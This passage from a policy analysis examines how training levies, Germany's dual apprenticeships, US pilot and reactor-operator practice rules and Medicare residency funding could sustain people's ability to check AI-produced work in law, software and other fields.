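Building workers move between firms as projects end, and main contractors get much of their labour from subcontractors. A firm that trains a bricklayer may therefore get little back, so Britain pools training money across the industry. Employers pay the Construction Industry Training Board (CITB) 0.35% of their payroll, plus 1.25% of what they pay to subcontractors whose tax they deduct at source (CITB's *What you pay and why*). They owe nothing on payments to subcontractors who receive the full amount and settle their own tax.

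A contractor that spends £1 million on wages and £1 million on subcontractors whose tax it deducts owes £16,000. If it employed everyone directly, it would owe £7,000. The higher rate on subcontractors stops contractors from escaping the levy by outsourcing work. But if the subcontractors settled their own tax, the contractor would owe only £3,500, although some of the subcontractors would owe levy on their own workers.

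CITB proposes the levy rates through a process it calls Consensus. Usually every three years, it asks the employers who pay the levy whether they agree with its proposals. The government then puts the rates to Parliament as a legal order. CITB reports that in the latest round, 67% of employers and 12 of 14 industry organizations supported keeping the same rates until 2029. The smallest firms pay nothing, and the threshold for this exemption will rise to £150,000 of combined wages and taxed subcontractor payments.

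Employers are more likely to accept a levy they have voted on, but they are unlikely to vote for large changes. One of the principles in CITB's *Levy Proposals 2026-29* is to limit any shift in the burden between trades, nations and employers of different sizes. The two levy rates will have stayed the same from 2021 to 2029, apart from a year at half rate because of Covid (CITB's *Previous Levy Rates and Thresholds*).

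Britain's construction levy pays for apprenticeships, other training and grants to employers, according to UK Construction Blog's *The CITB Levy Explained*. In March 2026, the minister Andrew Western asked MPs to approve the latest levy order and said that a 2023 review by Mark Farmer had confirmed the continued value of industry training boards (Hansard, *Draft Industrial Training Levy (Construction Industry Training Board) Order 2026*, 2026). Because he was seeking their approval, he had reason to emphasise the review's favourable findings.

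A minister's support and a vote of employers don't show that the levy produces more skilled workers. Results from Australia, where several states have similar construction funds, are discouraging. Smith and Billett note that building firms there consistently spend less on training than employers in most other industries. They might have spent even less without the funds, but the levies haven't made construction an industry that trains heavily.

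### A levy for law firms or software employers

Australia's experience suggests that a levy to maintain the supply of lawyers or programmers who can check AI should pay for new trainees, not for training in general. Under Bremen's bill, an employer could claim only after the apprenticeship had been registered with the responsible public body for at least four months (Land Bremen's *Gesetzentwurf Ausbildungsunterstützungsfonds* (2023)). A registered apprenticeship is much harder to fake than a course, but registration proves only that the trainee exists. A legal regulator could also register trainees and inspect records of the work they had checked without AI. Software has no comparable regulator, so the government would have to create one or rely on an outside examination.

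The levy rate would have to be much higher than in construction. A law firm with 250 staff and a payroll of £20 million would pay £70,000 at 0.35%. If each trainee needs a £20,000 grant to be worthwhile, that would cover three trainees. Supporting 15 would cost £300,000, or 1.5% of payroll.

#### Which employers should share the cost

A levy stops free-riding only if it covers the employers who poach trained workers. Bremen's levy doesn't cover all of them, because an apprentice trained there can take a job in neighbouring Lower Saxony, where employers pay nothing into the fund. An industry levy suits construction better than a regional one because most bricklayers stay in construction wherever they live.

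A levy on law firms alone would miss the legal departments of banks and other companies, which often hire lawyers whom law firms have trained. The gap would be even larger in software, since hospitals, car makers and retailers all employ programmers. Charging every employer for the lawyers or programmers on its staff would make more sense, but it would be harder to administer because employers could change job titles to avoid the charge.

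Letting the industry manage the money also carries risks. Dutch employers and unions run dozens of training funds under collective agreements, with levies of 0.1% to 0.7% of wages. According to one estimate that Smith and Billett cite, an average of only 40% of the money went directly to training.

#### Payroll, AI use or fees

All these levies are based on a firm's headcount or payroll, so if AI shrinks payrolls, revenue would fall just as trainees became more expensive to support. Berlin's 4.6% quota has a similar flaw. A firm with four apprentices among 100 staff falls short and has to pay, but if it replaces 20 of the other staff with AI, its share of apprentices rises to 5% and it pays nothing.

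The construction levy suggests one answer, which is to treat AI as a subcontractor. Suppose AI allows the law firm to cut its payroll from £20 million to £16 million. It spends £500,000 a year on AI, and competition reduces its fee income from £50 million to £48 million. The levy would change as follows:

| What the levy is charged on | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35% of payroll | £70,000 | £56,000 |
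| 0.35% of payroll and 1.25% of AI spending | £70,000 | £62,250 |
| 0.14% of fee income | £70,000 | £67,200 |

A 2.8% charge on AI spending would keep the total at £70,000. But revenue would fall if AI became cheaper, even if the firm used it for more work. Firms could also avoid the charge by running a free model on their own computers, and suppliers could hide the price of AI in the price of other software.

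A charge on fees avoids these problems because it applies whether a person or an AI system did the work. Australia already has levies of this kind. The state construction funds typically take 0.1% to 0.2% of the value of a building, and from 2003 customers in Victoria paid A$1 for every 1,000 bricks they bought for homes, to help train bricklayers. A charge on fees would suit law firms, but not a bank whose programmers write software for its own use. For such employers, a combined charge on programmers' pay and AI spending is probably the best available option, despite its gaps.

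Afrouzi and colleagues, like Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, want taxes high enough to change how much firms automate. A 2.8% levy would barely affect that decision, since in the earlier example a tax had to triple the price of AI before the firm would train a junior. At ordinary levy rates, the choice of what to charge the levy on mainly affects how much money it raises, and any increase in junior hiring has to come from the grants.

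## Germany's dual apprenticeship system

In Germany's dual system, apprentices learn at a firm and a vocational school, follow a national syllabus, and take a final examination that the firm does not mark. The system covers more than 320 occupations, including programmers, tax clerks and legal assistants, whose work AI can increasingly do. Around 400,000 firms train apprentices. Only about one in ten gets a grant for it, according to the federal institute for vocational training (BIBB, 2026). Firms that train nobody pay a levy only in a few industries and regions.

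### From contract to examination

A 20-year-old who wants to train as an application developer, a branch of the IT specialist occupation, applies to a software firm much as she would for a job. According to Le Mouillour (2026), writing for Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, the firm must then sign a written contract with her that covers pay, hours and leave, and the local chamber of commerce must register it. The firm must also turn the national training regulation for her occupation into a plan for her time there and provide a qualified trainer.

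For three years she spends about 70% of her time at the firm and the rest at school. The firm pays her for both. The legal minimum for apprenticeships starting in 2026 is €724 a month in the first year, though most collective agreements set higher pay.

| Who | What they do | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | Chooses the apprentice and trains her at work | Her pay, trainers and equipment |
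| Vocational school | Teaches at least 12 hours a week | Nothing, because the state funds it |
| Chamber | Registers contracts, checks firms and organizes examinations | Its own costs, from compulsory dues and fees |
| Unions and employers' associations | Negotiate pay, help write the syllabus and supply examiners | Their own representatives |
| Federal government | Issues the training regulation for each occupation | Research and support programmes |
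| State government | Runs the schools | Teachers |

Under the regulation for IT specialists, apprentices take a written exam about halfway through their training, which counts for 20% of their mark. At the end, they spend up to 80 hours on a real software project at their firm, document it, and present and defend it before an examining board of employers, employees and vocational teachers. The project counts for half of the mark. Three more written exams, one of them on algorithms, count for the remaining 30%. At one regional chamber (IHK), 220 of 251 application developers (88%) passed in 2024/25.

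### Why firms train people who can leave

Every German employer recognizes an apprentice's certificate, so by Becker's theory the firm that trained her should expect to lose her or have to pay her full value. In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), Acemoglu and Pischke offered an explanation for why firms train apprentices anyway. Rivals know only that she passed, but her own firm has watched her work for three years and knows how good she is.

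Suppose a firm trains 100 apprentices at a net cost of €24,000 each. Without training, each of them would produce €25,000 a year. Training raises the output of 60 strong apprentices to €50,000, and of 40 weak ones to €30,000. Ten of the strong ones then leave for personal reasons, and the firm lets the weak ones go. Other employers can't tell the two groups apart, so they offer all 50 leavers their average output:

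(10 × €50,000 + 40 × €30,000) ÷ 50 = €34,000

The firm can keep the other 50 strong workers by matching outside offers of €34,000, and it makes €16,000 a year on each. Training raised their output by €25,000 but their pay by only €9,000, a pattern economists call wage compression. If a rival offered €40,000, the firm would match it for anyone who produced more than that, so the rival would attract only workers who produced less.

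The firm's profit depends on how many people leave and what other employers know about them:

| Situation | Rivals' offer | Firm's yearly gain per apprentice trained | Years to recover €24,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | €34,000 | €8,000 | 3 |
| 30 strong workers leave instead of 10 | €38,600 | €3,400 | 7 |
| AI raises weak workers' output to €46,000 | €46,800 | €1,600 | 15 |
| Rivals can tell who is strong | €50,000 for the strong | 0 | Never |

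To test the theory, Acemoglu and Pischke looked at young men who left their training firms because the army had drafted them. The draft had nothing to do with how good they were at their jobs, so new employers had less reason to suspect that the training firms hadn't wanted to keep them. As predicted, the draftees later earned more than people who had left for other reasons.

Collective agreements also compress wages. If an agreement sets pay at €34,000 for everyone, an employer loses €9,000 a year on an untrained worker who produces €25,000, so it has good reason to train anyone it hires.

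AI could affect this incentive in two opposite ways. It may help weaker workers catch up, as in the third row of the table. HIIG's *Talent management in the age of generative AI* mentions a customer-service study in which less experienced staff worked faster and better with a chatbot. But AI may also make outside applicants harder to judge, since their code samples no longer show what they can do alone. That would increase the training firm's advantage over its rivals.

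The theory also implies that testing people's unaided skill might lead firms to train fewer people, because detailed public grades would show rivals whom to poach. A pass-or-fail result reveals less but still gives trainees something to show other employers, which makes low pay during training easier to accept.

### What apprentices cost and produce

BIBB surveyed 3,207 training firms about the 2022/23 training year. The average apprentice cost €26,210, of which 60% was the apprentice's pay and other personnel costs and 25% was trainers' time. The apprentice's work and a little grant money offset €18,124 of this, leaving a net cost of €8,086. BIBB valued the work at what the firm would have paid other employees to do it.

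Apprentices become much more useful as they learn. In three-year occupations, their average net cost falls from €11,818 in the first year to €3,534 in the third. Costs also vary widely between firms. About 26% of apprentices brought in more than they cost, while 16% had a net cost of over €20,000 a year.

Of the apprentices who finish, 62% are still at the firm that trained them after one year, 45% after three years and 36% after five. The five-year figure is 56% at the largest firms and 24% at firms with fewer than ten employees. Rhein-Zeitung's *Folge der Wirtschaftsflaute* (2026) reports that firms have recently kept on a smaller share of their apprentices in a weak economy, so these rates may have fallen.

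A firm that keeps an apprentice avoids the cost of finding and settling in a skilled worker, which averages €13,689. Since 62% of apprentices stay for at least a year, this saves about €8,500 per apprentice trained, compared with a net training cost of about €22,900 over three years. To recover the remaining €14,400, the firm needs the apprentices who stay to produce more than they are paid. At BIBB's retention rates, the average apprentice works at the firm for about 2.4 of the five years after training, so they would need to produce about €6,100 a year more than their pay. This estimate is rough because hiring costs vary widely, and half of firms spend less than €5,700.

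#### If AI did part of the apprentice's work

German firms, like the law firms in Garicano and Rayo's model, recover much of the cost of training from the trainee's work. Simple tasks, which a firm would otherwise give to unskilled staff, account for €7,045 of the average apprentice's output. If AI did these tasks for a tenth of the price, the apprentice's work on them would be worth about €700, and the net cost of an apprentice would rise by 78%, from €8,086 to about €14,400.

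AI could hit office occupations harder because it can also do some of their skilled tasks. *BIBB-Erhebung zu Kosten und Nutzen der betrieblichen Ausbildung 2022/2023* (Schönfeld and Wenzelmann, 2025) gives the costs for each occupation. The last column here shows what would happen if a third of the apprentice's output lost all its value.

| Occupation | Gross cost per year | Output | Net cost | Net cost after losing a third of output |
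|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT specialist | €29,700 | €22,000 | €7,700 | €15,000 |
| Legal assistant | €21,300 | €19,600 | €1,700 | €8,200 |
| Tax clerk | €28,000 | €18,600 | €9,400 | €15,600 |
| Bank clerk | €37,000 | €23,500 | €13,500 | €21,300 |

Now, apprentice legal assistants' work covers almost all of the cost of training them, so the same loss of work would make the net cost nearly five times as high.

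Lower pay could offset only part of the loss. Cutting an apprentice's pay from the average agreed wage of €1,209 a month to the legal minimum would save a firm about €4,300 a year, less than the €6,300 lost on simple tasks. Unions would also have to agree to the cut, and firms have been raising apprentices' pay to attract applicants.

Firms wouldn't necessarily stop training apprentices if it cost them more. They already spend a net €14,900 a year on each apprentice industrial mechanic, who trains partly in workshops where apprentices produce little. Apprentices had also moved towards harder work before most firms used generative AI. Between 2017/18 and 2022/23, the time they spent on skilled tasks rose from 50 to 65 days a year, while the time they spent on simple tasks fell from 45 to 38.

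AI might also make apprentices better at skilled work, but the value of that work would have to rise by about 60% to make up for the lost simple tasks. BIBB values an apprentice's hour of skilled work at half that of a skilled worker if the apprentice takes twice as long. AI therefore makes apprentices more valuable if it helps them catch up with skilled workers, but not if it speeds up both equally and the price of the work falls.

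The experience of the smallest firms suggests that higher costs could lead firms to stop training apprentices. Their net cost per apprentice rose by 77% after inflation between 2007 and 2022/23. Over about the same period, the share of all German firms that train apprentices fell from 24.1% to 18.9%, mainly because firms with fewer than ten employees stopped training. BIBB thinks cost may be one reason, but many small firms couldn't find apprentices.

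### Fewer places, but little sign yet that AI is the cause

Firms and apprentices signed about 476,000 new contracts in the year to September 2025, 2.1% fewer than a year earlier (BIBB, 2026). In the year to September 2026, firms reported 453,000 places to the federal employment agency, 31,000 fewer than the year before (Bundesagentur für Arbeit, *Ausbildungsmarktbilanz 2025/26*, 2026). At the end of that year, 48,000 places were unfilled and 46,000 applicants had neither a place nor an alternative. Many of the unfilled places were in construction, restaurants, food production and truck driving, so they were of little use to applicants who wanted to write software.

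The employment agency blames the weak economy for the fall in apprenticeship places. But IT specialist fell from the second most common apprenticeship among men in 2024 to the fourth in 2025 (Destatis' *Duale Berufsausbildung 2025*). That may simply reflect a weaker market for IT staff. Bitkom's *IT-Fachkräftemangel hat sich in den letzten drei Jahren halbiert* (2026) reports that the shortage of IT staff has halved in three years to 79,000, and that AI has so far cut few jobs.

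AI may be discouraging applicants as well as employers. *This time it's different* (2025), a Swiss study, found that young people searched less for apprenticeships after ChatGPT came out, especially in occupations that involve a lot of thinking and language. In Germany, the total number of applicants rose by 3,000 in the latest year, but applicants could still be moving from office jobs to manual ones. Subsidies for firms would do little to fill apprenticeships in occupations that young people avoid because they expect AI to take over.

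### Dual degrees

German law firms train legal assistants as apprentices, but lawyers study law at university and then do two years of state-paid practical training before their second state examination. Most dual occupations similarly rank below the graduate professions. DIHK, the chambers' national association, argues in *Vocational Training* (2026) that AI can't yet replace vocational competence, citing laying pipes, maintaining technical systems and cooking in a canteen. These examples support the claim, but they provide little evidence about the future of office occupations such as tax clerk.

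Dual degree programmes extend the model to some graduate jobs, mostly in business, engineering and IT. Students earn a wage from a firm and alternate between blocks of work there and blocks of study for a bachelor's degree. More than 100,000 students were on these programmes by the early 2020s. Some also complete an apprenticeship and take the chamber's examination. The others work at the firm without completing an apprenticeship, and their university sets and marks all their examinations.

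Dual degrees can also protect a firm against poaching. German law bars firms from making apprentices promise to stay after training, but the ban doesn't cover dual degrees that don't include an apprenticeship. Firms often require students on those degrees to stay for a few years or repay part of the cost, although courts strike down terms they consider unfair. Garicano and Rayo assume that trainees can't make a credible promise to pay later, but these contracts come close to such a promise.

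For software and accountancy, a dual degree is probably a better model than an ordinary apprenticeship. It combines theory with several years of supervised work and suits school leavers who want a degree. It would need an added outside examination, because a university that depends on partner firms for student places has some reason not to fail their employees.

The ordinary apprenticeship may still matter more than its status suggests. In 2025, 26% of new apprentices had qualified for higher education (Destatis' *26 % der neuen Auszubildenden hatten 2025 Abitur*). BIBB's *Designing transformation processes in AI* describes projections in which AI makes jobs at the skilled-worker level more important while specialist and expert jobs decline. But the projections draw partly on a 2024 survey of employees, and AI has improved a lot since then.

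### Copying the system abroad

Governments can copy the dual system's laws and syllabuses much more easily than the organizations that run it. Eastern Germany adopted West German training law and chambers at reunification in 1990, but the federal and state governments had to subsidize a large share of training places there for years because many firms were struggling and employers' associations were weak.

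In *Creating Cooperation* (2003), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared training reforms in eastern Germany and France in the 1990s. He found that firms hesitated to invest in training when they doubted that others would do the same. Reforms did better where governments could use what employers' associations knew about their members, such as which firms were undecided and what might persuade them. A ministry that offers every firm the same subsidy mostly lacks this information.

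German chambers know the local employers, partly because firms must belong to them, and can help to stop an unsuitable firm from taking apprentices. Spain introduced dual training in 2012, two years after it ended compulsory chamber dues. Its regions set many of their own rules, and some trainees had no employment contract and received only a grant or no pay. By the end of the decade, only a few percent of vocational students were in dual training. The lack of such chambers doesn't fully explain this, since Spain also had very high youth unemployment and many tiny firms.

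Wage bargaining is just as hard to copy. In a country where people change jobs often and individual pay varies widely, employers assume less about why someone left, so they bid more for trained workers. The second row of the earlier table shows this case, in which training takes seven years to pay off instead of three. Acemoglu and Pischke argue that both patterns can sustain themselves. Firms can afford to train when few people leave, because rivals distrust those who do, but they train less when many people leave and rivals pay them well. A few years of subsidy might not move a country from one pattern to the other.

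Common standards also depend on these organizations. German employers want a syllabus that suits their firms, while unions want one that lets apprentices change employers. Le Mouillour describes how both sides help write the syllabus. England has copied the national standards and the final assessment but gives unions a smaller role.

Legal regulators could do the chambers' work for lawyers, as Germany's bar associations already do for legal assistants, but most countries have no such regulator for software. Germany avoids this problem because its chambers of commerce admit firms by location, so the same chamber can examine programmers from a bank, a car maker and a software company.

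### What the examination proves

The final examination for IT specialists tests some work without AI. Half of the mark comes from written papers taken under supervision. The other half comes from a project that candidates carry out at their firm, where AI may write much of the code and documentation. The board can question them about the project, and someone who doesn't understand their own program will probably struggle to explain it. But the presentation and questions together last half an hour, which is not long enough to go through 80 hours of work.

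The supervised papers mostly ask candidates to plan and write software, which is a different task from finding a subtle fault in a program that looks right. The examiners could add a paper that asks candidates to find the errors in a set of AI-written programs, only some of them faulty, without help. All IT apprentices in the country would then have a reason to practise this, and their firms would have a reason to let them. In 2020 Germany added material on the digital world of work to the minimum content of its training regulations, so a change across many occupations is possible. Such a change would still need support from employers and unions, and some employers may see little point in training people for work they no longer do by hand.

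A recent experiment gives some reassurance about apprentices who use AI. BIBB's *KI erweitert das Aufgabenspektrum angehender IT-Fachkräfte* describes a trial with 673 final-year IT apprentices at 12 vocational schools. About half, chosen at random, worked with ChatGPT, and the others had neither AI nor the internet. The ChatGPT group scored much higher on a task at the level of the final examination and on two harder tasks like those of a newly hired software or network engineer. Everyone then answered questions about the work without aids, and the ChatGPT group did not do significantly worse.

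This result is milder than Shen and Tamkin's, whose programmers learned less when they used AI, most likely because the German apprentices had already trained for more than two years, while Shen and Tamkin tested people on a library that was new to them. The apprentices also answered the questions immediately after the tasks, so the study didn't measure how three years of training with AI would affect someone who starts at 17. In the same study, 77% of apprentices already used AI at their firm and 84% at school, but only 16% said their school taught them how to use it.

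Even a perfect examination would measure skill only at the start of a career. Lovett's substantive validation takes years of practice, and a newly qualified IT specialist has had three. The certificate also never expires, so someone who passes in 2026 will still be qualified in 2056, even if they haven't looked for a bug without AI since.

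## Practice rules for pilots and reactor operators

In the United States, airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators lose the right to work if they go too long without practice, whereas a German apprentice's certificate lasts for life. Machines have done much of the routine work in both jobs for decades, but people still have to take over when something goes wrong. Pilots must make a minimum number of takeoffs and landings. Reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts and pass an annual test.

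### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

US airlines can't use a pilot who hasn't made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. The current rule is in *Pilot qualification* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. A pilot can make the takeoffs and landings in an approved simulator, but the airline has to fill every crew seat and run the session like a normal flight, without skipping ahead to the next landing.

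A pilot who falls short must make three takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, who assesses other pilots. They must include a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument landing in the worst conditions in which the airline may land. The check pilot then has to certify that the pilot is proficient, and can ask for more manoeuvres first. For relief pilots on international flights, renewing their landing currency in a simulator is a routine chore, according to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*

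The airline rule doesn't mention flying by hand. By contrast, captains of passenger charter flights must have made their three takeoffs and landings as "sole manipulator of the flight controls" (eCFR's *Pilot qualifications*). Suppose an airline pilot turns on the autopilot 20 seconds after takeoff and turns it off 90 seconds before landing. Three such flights include less than six minutes of manual flying, yet they satisfy the airline rule for another three months.

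### How flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots flew with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

The pilots had lost little of their skill at flying by hand. Only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, turned off. But when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments. They missed their assigned speed or altitude more often than with the autopilot on, though the differences could be due to chance.

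The pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of flight computer, all but one made at least one serious error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the published minimum height. Most of them could still operate the old equipment, but they failed to consult their charts and work out what came next.

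The researchers also secretly disabled the cockpit's warning system and made some instruments fail. When the altimeter gave a false reading, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 still followed it to the wrong altitude. The participants in Vicente and Matute's experiment were likewise misled by an error they had noticed. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow down until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

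Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. They describe an older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues that did measure this. After four months without flying, newly trained pilots had kept most of their control skills, but their memory for procedures and ability to recognize problems had deteriorated significantly. Checking AI output depends mostly on mental skills like these.

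#### The 126 pilots

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) measured control skills more finely and did find a weakness. In the study, 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline flew a ten-minute simulated approach to Munich in cloud and gusty wind, without an autopilot or flight director. The outcome was how far they strayed from the ideal path. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, give the pilots' experience:

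| Group | Pilots | Average landings in the past 30 days | Average career flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 16.1 | 3,438 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 16.6 | 11,276 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 2.4 | 7,204 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 3.5 | 14,969 |

The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, although their captains had by far the most experience. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flight hours or years since flight school. These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, because a pilot can drift further from the ideal path without making an error large enough for them to count.

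At these rates, long-haul pilots make about 7 to 11 landings in 90 days, more than twice the US minimum. If lack of practice explains their lower accuracy, the US minimum is too low to prevent skill from declining. The study doesn't show that these pilots were unsafe. The two groups also flew different aircraft, an Airbus A320 and an A340, which could explain part of the difference in accuracy, although Airbus designed them to handle alike.

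Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest letting long-haul crews fly some short routes. A long flight may carry three or four pilots but ends in only one landing, so a senior pilot who takes the landing for practice leaves a junior pilot without one. Law firms would face the same problem if AI left them with only a few contracts a month for people to review by hand.

### Advice that nobody measured

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported a rise in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often when the workload was low (*Manual Flight Operations*, 2013). According to the European regulator, EASA, some European airlines required full automation except for takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to switch it off whenever possible at lower altitudes.

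Three years later, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not tell how often pilots flew by hand (DOT Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). FAA officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide data supported that figure. The auditors visited nine airlines chosen at random from 81. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and one of those allowed it mainly in "low-threat" environments, though its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them.

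Asking pilots how often they fly by hand would not have filled the gap. *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) tested 30 airline pilots on five basic manoeuvres without automation. The inspector general reports that 80% said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet, but their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a scale where the FAA's standard was 4.

The audit also covered monitoring, the part of a pilot's job most like checking AI. One pilot flies or manages the automation while another watches the instruments and cross-checks what the first is doing. An earlier study found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents, but only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors reviewed mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they didn't know how to assess it beyond listening for pilots' call-outs. The inspector general asked for measurable standards. The FAA agreed to define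 pilots' monitoring duties but refused to make metrics the basis for training.

For manual flying, the FAA pointed to a training rule it had issued in November 2013, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*. The rule, which airlines had until 2019 to adopt, requires pilots to practise skills including recovering from stalls and flying without reliable airspeed readings. Airlines must also test whether pilots can fly a departure and an arrival by hand. The inspector general replied that the FAA had not shown that this would be enough practice.

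The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) advised airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless they had scientific evidence for the number, although the FAA's own 90-day rule is also a quota. The advice is reasonable, since a fixed quota might push a tired crew to fly by hand in bad weather. But nobody can work out the right number without recording how much pilots fly by hand and how well they then perform.

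The latest guidance, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying by hand, and that airlines should identify suitable opportunities to practise and regularly review their policies against operational data. None of this is binding, and in July 2026 the minimum practice required was still three takeoffs and landings.

### Shifts, tests and simulated emergencies

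Reactor operators have a stricter rule than pilots. To keep an active licence at a US power reactor, an operator must do the job for at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter, according to eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time quarter. Before returning, an operator who falls short must work 40 hours, including a full tour of the plant, under another operator's direction. The employer must then certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

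Operators could meet this minimum on shifts when nothing goes wrong, so they also have to pass an operating test every year and a written exam in each training cycle, which lasts up to two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can give both tests itself instead of accepting the employer's. Anyone who does badly has to retrain, and the plant must keep their exam answers until the licence comes up for renewal.

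The regulations also list emergencies that operators must practise. Every year they rehearse loss of coolant, electrical power and feedwater, among others. Every two years they practise events such as a failed nuclear instrument or a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the chain reaction. They can practise on a simulator if it closely resembles their own plant. A plant can replace the list with its own programme if the NRC approves it, but operators must still take the annual test.

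In July 2026 the NRC proposed rewriting much of its reactor licensing framework. The proposed changes don't include the regulations on operators' licences, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### Counting practice or testing performance

A count of hours or landings is easy to verify, and requiring a minimum makes employers give people that work. But a count can reward the wrong activity. Suppose one lawyer approves 200 AI-reviewed contracts in a quarter and another reads 20 without AI. A rule that counts contracts would credit the first lawyer with ten times as much practice, although the second has probably had more practice at finding errors.

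A test measures people's unaided skill only if they take it without the tool. One check pilot told the inspector general that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during assessments, to avoid mistakes. Even without the tool, people may do better on a test than at work because they know what is coming. The inspector general cites a 2013 NASA study in which pilots faced emergencies both as presented in training and in less predictable conditions. It found that their training might not carry over to real flights. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed, perhaps because they always practised the same few failures.

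The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) lets airlines rely more on tests by replacing fixed training hours with training and assessment based on a detailed analysis of the job. This avoids wasting time on people who are already proficient, but a pilot who passes may still get little manual practice before the next test.

The reactor rules combine the two approaches. The shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, and the test and simulator cover events they may never see at work. This combination is a better model for checking AI than the pilots' count, especially where serious errors are rare. But *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* reviews no evidence that isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors unaided.

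### Why regulators can enforce these rules

The FAA and the NRC have advantages that most regulators lack. They oversee relatively few employers, and they can ground a pilot or revoke an operator's licence. Approved simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. Accidents are also hard to hide. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the speed drop too far. Members of Congress requested the inspector general's audit, which cites that crash.

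| | Software | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few employers | No | Only among the largest banks and audit firms | No |
| A licence to lose | Rarely | In some jobs, such as auditing | Yes |
| Approved simulators | None, but easy to build | None, but old accounts could serve | None, but old disputes could serve |
| Visible accidents | Often | Sometimes, after years | Rarely |

Software companies could build good simulators cheaply by planting known bugs in copies of their own programs, and outages often reveal real mistakes within hours. But most programmers have no licence that a regulator could suspend. Lawyers have licences, but a badly drafted clause may cause no trouble for ten years, and the client may never learn who missed it. Auditing comes closest to meeting all four conditions, because auditors need a licence, a few firms audit most large companies, and old accounts with known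 frauds could provide realistic practice.

Manual practice is also harder to verify in an office. An aircraft can record when the autopilot is on, but someone would have to supervise a lawyer reading without AI, at least when the reading counts towards a licence.

Aviation has all four advantages and still ended up with a rule that doesn't measure manual flying. Regulators in fields with fewer of them would have to be more careful about what they count.

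### Who pays for the practice

Employers initially pay for the required practice, including simulator time, instructors' wages and any added cost of scheduling shifts around it. They can pass some of this cost on to passengers and electricity customers. Because the rules cover every US airline or power reactor, no employer can undercut its competitors by skipping the practice.

Poaching is also less of a problem in nuclear power than in most professions. A reactor operator's licence covers only one facility and expires when the operator leaves the employer. A rival that hires the operator gets someone with experience but has to obtain a new licence for them. This protects the first employer's investment but also makes it harder for operators to change jobs.

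Suppose a legal regulator required lawyers to review contracts without AI for 56 hours a quarter, or 224 hours a year. If a lawyer's time costs £100 an hour and AI would have cut the review time by 90%, the rule would cost the firm about £20,000 a year per lawyer. Spending one supervised day a quarter finding planted errors would cost £3,200 a year per lawyer, plus the cost of preparing the material, but nobody knows whether a day would be enough.

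A rule attached to lawyers' licences would also cover lawyers who work for banks and other companies, whom a levy on law firms would miss. But because firms would pay for each licensed lawyer's required practice, they could save money by employing fewer lawyers. Regulations set a minimum crew for airlines, so an airline can't avoid the cost of practice by flying with fewer pilots than that. A law firm could give one lawyer twice as many AI drafts to approve, unless another rule limited how much one person may check.

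## Publicly funded medical residencies and minimum reading volumes

Medical graduates in the United States usually can't practise independently until they complete at least three years of residency, which is supervised full-time work, mostly in hospitals. The federal government helps pay for it. England's levy, by contrast, funds training that most people can do their jobs without. Doctors who read mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer, must also keep reading a minimum number after they qualify, and AI is reducing the number of readings to be divided among them.

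### How Medicare pays for residents

About 158,000 residents were in training in 2023/24, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Graduate Medical Education* (2025). Hospitals choose how many to train and in which specialties, but an accrediting body checks that the hospitals have enough staff, facilities and patients.

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, paid teaching hospitals $21.2 billion for training in the 2023 fiscal year. Direct payments of $6.1 billion went towards the salaries of residents and their supervisors. Indirect payments of $15.0 billion went towards the higher cost of treating patients in a teaching hospital, where residents work more slowly and order extra tests. The money supported about 120,000 full-time posts, at an average of $53,000 in direct and $121,000 in indirect payments per post.

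Medicare calculates the direct payment as

funded residents × per-resident amount × Medicare's share of inpatient days

The per-resident amount reflects what the hospital spent on training in the mid-1980s, updated for inflation. It averages a little over $130,000 but ranges from $14,000 to $307,000. Hospitals receive only part of it because Medicare pays only for its own patients' share.

The indirect payment is a percentage added to what Medicare pays for each hospital stay. For a hospital with r residents per bed, the main part of it is

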